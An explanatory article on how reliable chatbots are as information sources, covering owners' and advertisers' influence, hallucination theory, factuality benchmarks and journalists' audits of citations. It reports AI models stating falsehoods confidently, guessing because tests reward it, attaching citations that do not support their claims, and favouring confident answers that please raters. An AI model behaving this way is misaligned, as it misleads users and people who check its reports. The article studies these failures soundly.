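# Chatbots as information sources: how reliable they are, how developers correct their bias, and what owners and advertising do to their answers

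## How a chatbot produces an answer, and who can change it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The most famous is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. People use chatbots to draft letters, write software and pass the time. They also ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia, such as what a word means, whether two medicines are safe to take together, or who won an election.

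The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that about half used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. Fewer people use them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), which draws on a Pew survey from August 2026, found that 15% of adults got news from a chatbot at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 65% never did.

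The worldwide figures come from OpenAI and need more care. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, put its users at 1.2 billion a week and its search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's. Fry counted only questions that triggered a web search, so the figure could understate how often people look things up on ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison with Google. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) instead reports the share of consumer messages that seek information, which is now about one in five, roughly the same as the share that ask for help with writing.

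### The path of one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. The right answer is that an occasional dose of ibuprofen causes most people no trouble, but regular use can weaken the blood-pressure drug and strain the kidneys.

The developer (the company that builds the system) does most of the work behind a chatbot's answer months before the question, when it trains a language model. A language model is the part of the chatbot that writes the answer, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The training procedure then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came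 next. The penalty is 1.61 if *p* is 0.2 and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that the penalty shrinks over trillions of words.

After training, the model consists of adjusted numbers and has no stored library of documents. If enough of the training text linked ibuprofen to problems with blood-pressure drugs, the model will tend to reproduce the link, but it has no record of which text the link came from. It also contains nothing published after the training text ends. The same process can produce a hallucination, a plausible but false statement with no sign of doubt.

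Several parties have already influenced the result. The developer chooses and filters the text. Writers of web pages supply it, including medical journals, drug companies' marketing departments and anonymous forum users. Governments influence the result indirectly, through what they allow people to publish and what material they allow developers to use.

After this first training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer puts it through post-training. Typically, the model writes several answers to the same question, people or machines rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. This process shapes how long its answers are, how often it adds a warning, and what it refuses. The developer writes the raters' instructions, which determine, for example, whether "ask your pharmacist" counts as helpful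 or evasive. The company's owners can overrule its staff, and a government can overrule both. Chinese rules in force since August 2023, for instance, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

The model receives the question about ibuprofen along with a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. The system prompt is written in ordinary sentences, which a company can rewrite in an afternoon without retraining the model. The change reaches every user at once, and users usually can't see it. This is the cheapest way for an owner to change the chatbot's answers.

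Instructions can also come from other businesses, since many firms build their own products on a model they rent. OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, covers such cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, from the businesses building on its models and from users, and that the higher authority prevails when they conflict. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) reserved a top level for rules that neither those businesses nor users can override, most of them prohibitions. The October 2025 version, also by OpenAI (2025), told the model to obey businesses and users except where an instruction falls into set categories that call for a refusal or a safer reply. A pharmacy chain could therefore build an assistant on a rented model and instruct it to mention the chain's own painkillers first. A customer asking about lisinopril would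 get the recommendation without seeing the instruction.

The chatbot then either answers from the model's memory alone or uses retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to draw on while answering. In a web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The marketing-software firm Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions using search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the period it studied, according to MediaPost. Even at the high end of that range, many answers come from memory.

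Retrieval gives search engines influence over a chatbot's answer, because their ranking determines which pages the model gets. The user may not know whose ranking it is. Fortune (2024) reported that when ChatGPT's search launched, OpenAI said it used a mix of search technologies but did not name all its partners. Two years later, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American site The Verge, still said only that ChatGPT probably relied on Microsoft's Bing for a large part of its search, along with OpenAI's own index. Retrieval also gives people who write web pages a second way to influence answers, which is faster than through training data. A page published yesterday can affect an answer today, which gives a seller of supplements, for example, a strong incentive to publish one.

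The model then writes the answer one fragment at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it has just computed. Because this choice usually involves chance, two people who ask the same question can get answers that differ in wording and sometimes in substance. The user's phrasing can also affect the answer, so "Ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, right?" may get a different response from a neutral question about whether the two drugs are safe together.

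After the chatbot writes an answer, a separate program called a filter can block or replace it before it reaches the screen if it breaks the developer's rules or a country's law. Advertisers can also pay to appear on the screen. ChatGPT already carries advertisements, and 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that these would include pictures of sponsored products, whereas earlier ones had only a company's name, logo and link.

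Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers "yes, that's safe". The reader cannot tell from the sentence what went wrong. The model may have made a factual error, from memory or from a bad page. An owner or a paying partner may have steered the answer. Or quality may have declined over time, because the company switched to a cheaper model that handles the question worse than the old one did. If the question had been about the minimum wage, the fault could also be political slant, a systematic tilt toward one side in what an answer includes, omits, stresses or refuses. People often call all four faults "bias", but they have different causes and fixing one may not fix the others, just as better citations do little about an owner who decides which subjects the chatbot avoids.

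### Search engines, encyclopedias and the AI summary

A traditional search engine only matches the question against an index of pages, ranks the matches and shows a list of links. For the ibuprofen question, the reader might see a hospital's page, a drug-information site and a forum, and has to decide which to believe. The ranking is also a judgement, made by a company that sells advertising around it. But the reader sees several named sources side by side and can notice when they disagree.

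An encyclopedia, like a chatbot, spares readers from judging the evidence themselves, but it makes those judgements easier to check. A Wikipedia article has footnotes and a public record of every edit, including the time and the account that made it. If a drug company's employee softened the paragraph on kidney damage, anyone could find the change and reverse it. Everyone also reads the same article, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for one person, and no public log shows how last month's answer to the same question differed. Tampering is therefore harder to catch in a chatbot, even when the chatbot is more accurate than the encyclopedia.

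The AI summary, the machine-written answer above the links on a results page, falls between a search engine and a chatbot. Google calls its version an AI Overview. The search engine finds pages, and a language model (Gemini, in Google's case) condenses what they contain. The links stay on the page so readers can check the sources. People don't have to choose to use these summaries, which helps explain their reach. Someone who has never opened a chatbot has quite possibly relied on a language model for information. Gottfried and colleagues reported that in Pew's February survey, six in ten US adults said they read AI summaries, while four in ten searched for information with a chatbot. By August, 59% were seeing the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, according to Eddy (2026) in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*. Eddy acknowledges that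 people may simply be noticing them more.

### What makes a source trustworthy

A trustworthy source is usually right, signals when it may be wrong, makes claims that others can check, and has no interests that run against the reader's. A source can meet some of these conditions and not others. A brilliant doctor who never admits doubt is usually right but doesn't warn patients when she may be wrong. An anonymous tip may be true and modestly worded but impossible to check. A salesman can say only accurate things and still leave out the cheaper product because his interests conflict with the buyer's.

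The technical name for the condition about signalling doubt is calibration, the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. A source is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

Calibration, the match between how certain a chatbot sounds and how often it is right, helps readers decide which answers to check. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 medical questions and get 80 right. The first sounds certain every time. The second sounds certain on 75 answers, of which 70 are right, and hedges on the other 25, of which only 10 are right. To catch the first chatbot's 20 errors, a reader has to check all 100 answers. Checking just the second chatbot's 25 hedged answers catches 15 of its 20 errors.

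A well-calibrated source is not necessarily accurate. A source that answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and gave its confidence as 50% each time, would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

The condition about interests is different because it depends on the kind of source the reader is using. People rely on a thermometer, which may be faulty but gains nothing from a wrong reading, so its past record is a fair guide to its next reading. People trust a financial adviser, who may earn a commission. The adviser's record is a weaker guide because he or she can give sound advice for years and then slant it when that is profitable, most likely on a point the client can't check. The company behind a chatbot can change its answers at any time, so an error rate measured in March does not settle what the company will do in June, even though the chatbot feels like a thermometer.

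Companies want to keep their users, and users leave a chatbot that misleads them, so the interests of the two largely align on errors that users notice. They align less well when an answer mentions one brand of painkiller and omits another, because users are unlikely to notice the omission.

What a company stands to gain depends a good deal on who pays it. Other businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and filed in October to sell shares to the public, and its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the vote, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

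| Chatbot | Owner | Owner's main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Business customers (over half, by Sacra's estimate), then personal subscriptions |
| Gemini | Google (Alphabet) | Advertising, above all on search |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing |
| Meta AI | Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Grok | SpaceX | Satellite internet and rocket launches |
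| Claude | Anthropic | Access to its models, sold mostly to businesses |

A company's main source of income may not be how it makes money from the person typing the question. Of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a little over 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. The rest cost OpenAI money with every answer, and advertising is the obvious way to earn it back. In April 2026, the company expected $2.5 billion from advertising that year and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on a source familiar with presentations to investors.

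## Why models state false things with confidence

A chatbot that answers without searching the web will sometimes hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

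*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives what is now the best-known explanation of hallucination. The paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises an earlier version, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. According to the paper, the first stage of training would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Later training fails to remove them because most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

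### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

The mathematical part compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. A model that writes only true statements has in effect already judged all the false alternatives and passed them over. So if a model would be bad at judging some kind of statement, it will also be bad at writing it. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

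err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible statements that are false, and the bars mean the number of statements in each set.
- err is the probability that the model writes something from E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The judge sees a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half of it false statements picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise.
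- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements above that cut-off and how often the training text contains them.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates an equal probability. One date is valid and 364 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, and the judge rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the mixture and wrong about the valid half, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since no date is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The inequality then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, as one would expect for a blind guess at a birthday. With spelling, by contrast, a good model can tell right from wrong almost perfectly, so err_iiv is close to zero and the inequality permits an error rate of zero.

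The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. A false statement that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. For valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects, the argument depends on calibration. If these make up a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output also falls below the cut-off. Valid statements below the cut-off can make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that tenth must be false.

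The result depends on δ being small, which ordinary training tends to ensure. If a model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training penalty, so training pushes the model toward that correction. A model therefore makes things up after its first training partly because it is well calibrated. To avoid errors, it would have to say "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote its training text did.

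### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory predicts that the share of false answers should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

The reasoning goes back to a method that the mathematician Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone catches 100 fish from a lake, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. The chance that the next fish belongs to a species not yet caught is then roughly 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many similar facts the text lacks. The model has learned from the text that people answer questions about birthdays with a date,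 so it gives a date even for birthdays that the text doesn't include.

The exact bound subtracts three corrections from the share of once-seen facts: 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and δ, where |E| is the number of wrong dates per person and *N* is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the first two corrections are about half a percentage point each. If the share of once-seen facts is 20%, the error rate is therefore at least about 19%, minus δ. With a million examples, the second correction would be almost 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small collections of text. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

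This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often get wrong a date that appears only in one obituary, though it does not explain every error. Books and articles usually appear many times online, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the problem here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models have a similar weakness with spelling puzzles, because they receive a word like "DEEPSEEK" as a few fragments and not as letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it repeatedly answered 2 or 3. A newer DeepSeek model that spelled the word out step by step got the right answer, 1. Models also repeat falsehoods that appear in their training text, although post-training removes some of the common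 ones.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, and does so to some extent. But developers choose between methods and models by their test scores, and most tests count only right answers. Like a student taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes, a model scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know", even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

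Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing some false statements.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and telling the model how its answers will be scored. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more confident than the threshold.

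With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake, and the *Nature* version has 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, the same answer would earn 0.6 points on average and abstaining would earn none, so the model should guess. Test designers can set the threshold to suit the stakes. A pub quiz might use *t* = 0, which is ordinary scoring, while a question about mixing medicines might justify *t* = 0.99, where one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones.

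Exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating this rule in the question, where the model can act on it, and applying it to the well-known tests, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, they had each model answer a question twice, compare its answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Once the scoring rule was part of the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero, though at zero they had it pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

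### Factual tests and current scores

The questions in that experiment came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. A typical one asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a model should get as many answers right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. But developers often report only the share of right answers. Google researchers later made SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions.

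Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model states something false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post on the research, compares o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. The older model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. When they did answer, o4-mini was wrong about three times in four and GPT-5-thinking-mini a little over half the time. The newer model's error rate is still poor, but it gave about a third as many false answers.

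Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again, this time telling both models to make their best guess. The newer model got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The newer model could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly, but in the first comparison it had left out its weaker guesses.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes mistakes in its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answer. The model can't search the web and is told to answer only if confident. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always declined would get 0. Answering therefore raises the score on average only when the model is more than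 50% likely to be right.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. A model that got 98 out of 100 questions right and the other two wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
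|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | October 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |

The table contains published figures and simple calculations based on them, so some entries may be off by a point or two, and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 may be off by somewhat more. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy in 2025, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

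The best net score was 4.8 when Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, the highest so far. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain such results, because scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

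Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5, 67.2% against 65.4%. But it also gave wrong answers to more of the rest instead of declining, so its net score stayed about the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, made its model more willing to decline. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

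Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version of Artificial Analysis' list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate alone is little evidence of how much a model knows, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly everything it is unsure of. This makes it safe to consult but may leave the user with few answers.

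Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ widely from those measured by others. On launch day, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI described the changes to its figures as fixes. The 2% does not contradict the 51% from Artificial Analysis, because the two tests use different questions and counting methods. A hallucination rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

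Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines four kinds of test, in which the model answers from memory, searches the web, works from a supplied document or answers questions about an image.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Models have some of the information they would need to sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before post-training, but matched it less closely afterward. The agreement check in the 2026 experiment worked because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer the second time.

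Models state false things with confidence partly because post-training teaches them the preferences of human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of research on the weaknesses of language models, reports that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. The review also finds that the mismatch between confidence and correctness is greatest on rare topics, where the model has seen little text. Readers are also least likely to notice mistakes on these topics.

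Models also showed overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They were asked to state their confidence in their answers, and in mid-2025 most had calibration errors above 70%. A model would have an error that large if it claimed to be 90% sure of its answers and got fewer than 20% of them right. These models are now old, and the questions were unusually hard. Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination in any case, since a model could give only false answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and have no calibration error.

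Their own experiment provides newer and more practical evidence. When they told the four models that they would lose 3 points for each mistake, all four ended up with negative scores, and the same happened at 9 points. Saying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. The models did decline more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This suggests that asking a chatbot to answer only if it is sure will help somewhat but won't guarantee a correct answer.

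### Objections to the account

Abbott, in the blog post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, argues that false output is unsurprising because developers train language models to produce fluent text, not to tell true statements from false ones. On this view, rewarding a model for admitting doubt treats it as something that knows things, which it was never meant to be. This fairly describes the first training and is close to what the theorem assumes, but it is less convincing as an argument against rewarding models for admitting doubt. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini, mostly where it would have been wrong, so training can strengthen this ability, whether or not one calls it knowledge.

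Kalai and colleagues dispute others' claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that this holds only for models that have had just their initial training. A program with a list of known answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They are correct, but such a program would be nearly useless, and in practice what matters is how many good answers a developer must give up to remove a bad one. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this number can be low, at least for a model that starts out guessing at almost everything.

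A commercial objection seems harder to answer. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, a share Xing considers conservative. That number is doubtful because it rests on the analysis of rare facts in OpenAI's paper, and people also ask about many common ones. Even on AA-Omniscience's expert questions, Claude Fable 5.2 left at most about 9% unanswered. But the incentive Xing describes is real. If users, like raters, prefer confident answers, a company that trains its chatbot to say "I don't know" may lose them to a rival that doesn't. This pressure is closely related to sycophancy.

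The claim that leading tests reward guessing has also become less true since 2025. Artificial Analysis publishes a widely followed ranking of models, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company dropped three older tests from it, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience. That test is now one of nine in the ranking, so wrong answers lower a model's rank. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although the 50% threshold is far too lax for medical questions. OpenAI's researchers also placed much of the blame on other people's tests, but OpenAI itself chose to release o4-mini, which answered 99% of SimpleQA's questions and got three-quarters of them wrong.

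Kalai and colleagues concede some limits. Real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly may still misjudge an ordinary question. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful replies in between, such as "probably 1912, but check". Web search can supply facts the model never learned, but when it finds nothing convincing, a test that gives no credit for saying so still rewards a guess.

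## What web search and citations add, and where they fail

Web search gives a chatbot facts that the model never learned and lets it show readers where a claim comes from. An answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril might link to a hospital's page on blood-pressure drugs, so readers can check the answer against it. The link is useful only if the page is reliable and supports the claim. In tests from 2025 and 2026, chatbots often cited pages that were unreliable or did not support their claims.

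### From question to citation

A chatbot that searches the web works in five steps: it writes queries, finds pages, selects passages, writes the answer and attaches citations. Small failure rates at each step add up. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 77% of the time.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) includes examples of failures at every step. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search) answered questions about the news.

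The model may not search at all, or may search for the wrong thing. In late May 2025, Gemini answered a question from the Dutch broadcaster NOS by naming Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. The answer had no links, so it probably came from the model's training data rather than a search. A user's wording can also produce a bad query. If someone asks why a minister resigned when the minister is still in office, the model may search for pages about a resignation that never happened. Queries can also miss pages that exist. Perplexity answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, though RTP had published articles about it.

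The search engine may then return poor or outdated pages. Copilot wrote that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both used a Czech site that Czech military intelligence had listed as spreading Russian disinformation. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

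Chatbots may also be unable to read good pages, because many broadcasters block them from their sites. The broadcasters lifted these blocks for the study, so the chatbots would have had fewer good pages to use under ordinary conditions. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the EBU suggests this may be why ChatGPT cited Wikipedia so often.

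When the system splits a page into passages, it can lose the date, headline or label that shows readers how to take the text. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column. It presented as fact the column's joke that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility.

The model can also misread a passage that the system chose well. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Models also paraphrase text that they should quote exactly. Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article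 she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had serious problems with those quotes.

Finally, the citation may be wrong. In many systems the model produces citations the same way it produces the rest of the text, by predicting which source belongs after a sentence, and this doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called the results "ceremonial citations", references that suggest thorough research but don't back up the claims. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT sometimes invented links, including links to pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers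 who followed an invented link to its site would think it had quietly deleted an article.

### How the broadcasters graded the answers

The EBU study covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The organisers based the questions on what audiences search for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them to be difficult. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to local ones, without knowing which chatbot had written each. They assessed accuracy, sourcing and context, as well as whether the answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

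A problem counted as "significant" if it materially affected the aspect the journalist was grading. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Most of the answers in the 45% were accurate enough but had an unhelpful link or left out something a newcomer would need. Counting minor problems too, 81% of answers had at least one.

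The results for each chatbot show why the kinds of problem need separating:

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column comes from the counts in the study's appendix. Gemini was by far the worst chatbot overall, yet it had the fewest serious factual errors outside quotations. It did badly on quotations, with serious problems in 20% of the answers that included quotations, but it stood out because of its sourcing. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made claims such as "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to a different outlet. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers.

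The wording of the questions may partly explain the false attributions. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by mentioning NPR without using it as a source. Few ordinary users make that request, so they would probably see fewer false attributions than the journalists did.

Results also varied widely by topic. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots did worst on stories where the facts had changed several times and old reports were still online.

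The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the results for its own questions can be compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, and answers with no direct link almost disappeared, while Gemini's sourcing barely changed. The comparison is rough because the test conditions changed. The first round used paid versions of most of the chatbots and the second used free ones, which should have made the later results look worse. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which should have made them look better. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, and with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a change that small could be chance.

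Public broadcasters are not neutral judges of chatbots, because they compete with them for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But the grading was blind, the definitions were reasonable, and many of the errors are obvious, such as misidentifying the pope. A bigger limitation is the age of the results, since the versions tested ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

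Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take them several hours, a problem that depends little on the version of the model. A reader with a question about tariffs will not spend that long, so readers often take citations as a sign of reliability without checking them.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

In early 2025, chatbots with web search often failed even to identify where a text came from. In a test published that March, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of them excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The task was narrow, and those products are now out of date.

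The largest recent study of whether citations support AI answers is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sample verdicts.

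Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview, for example, stated that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Overviews contain about 13 claims on average, so even with most claims supported, about 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

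The true rate is probably lower than one in nine. The researchers could not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, so they counted a claim that Google took from a video there as unsupported. If such pages supported all the claims that might have come from them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the measured rate, because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

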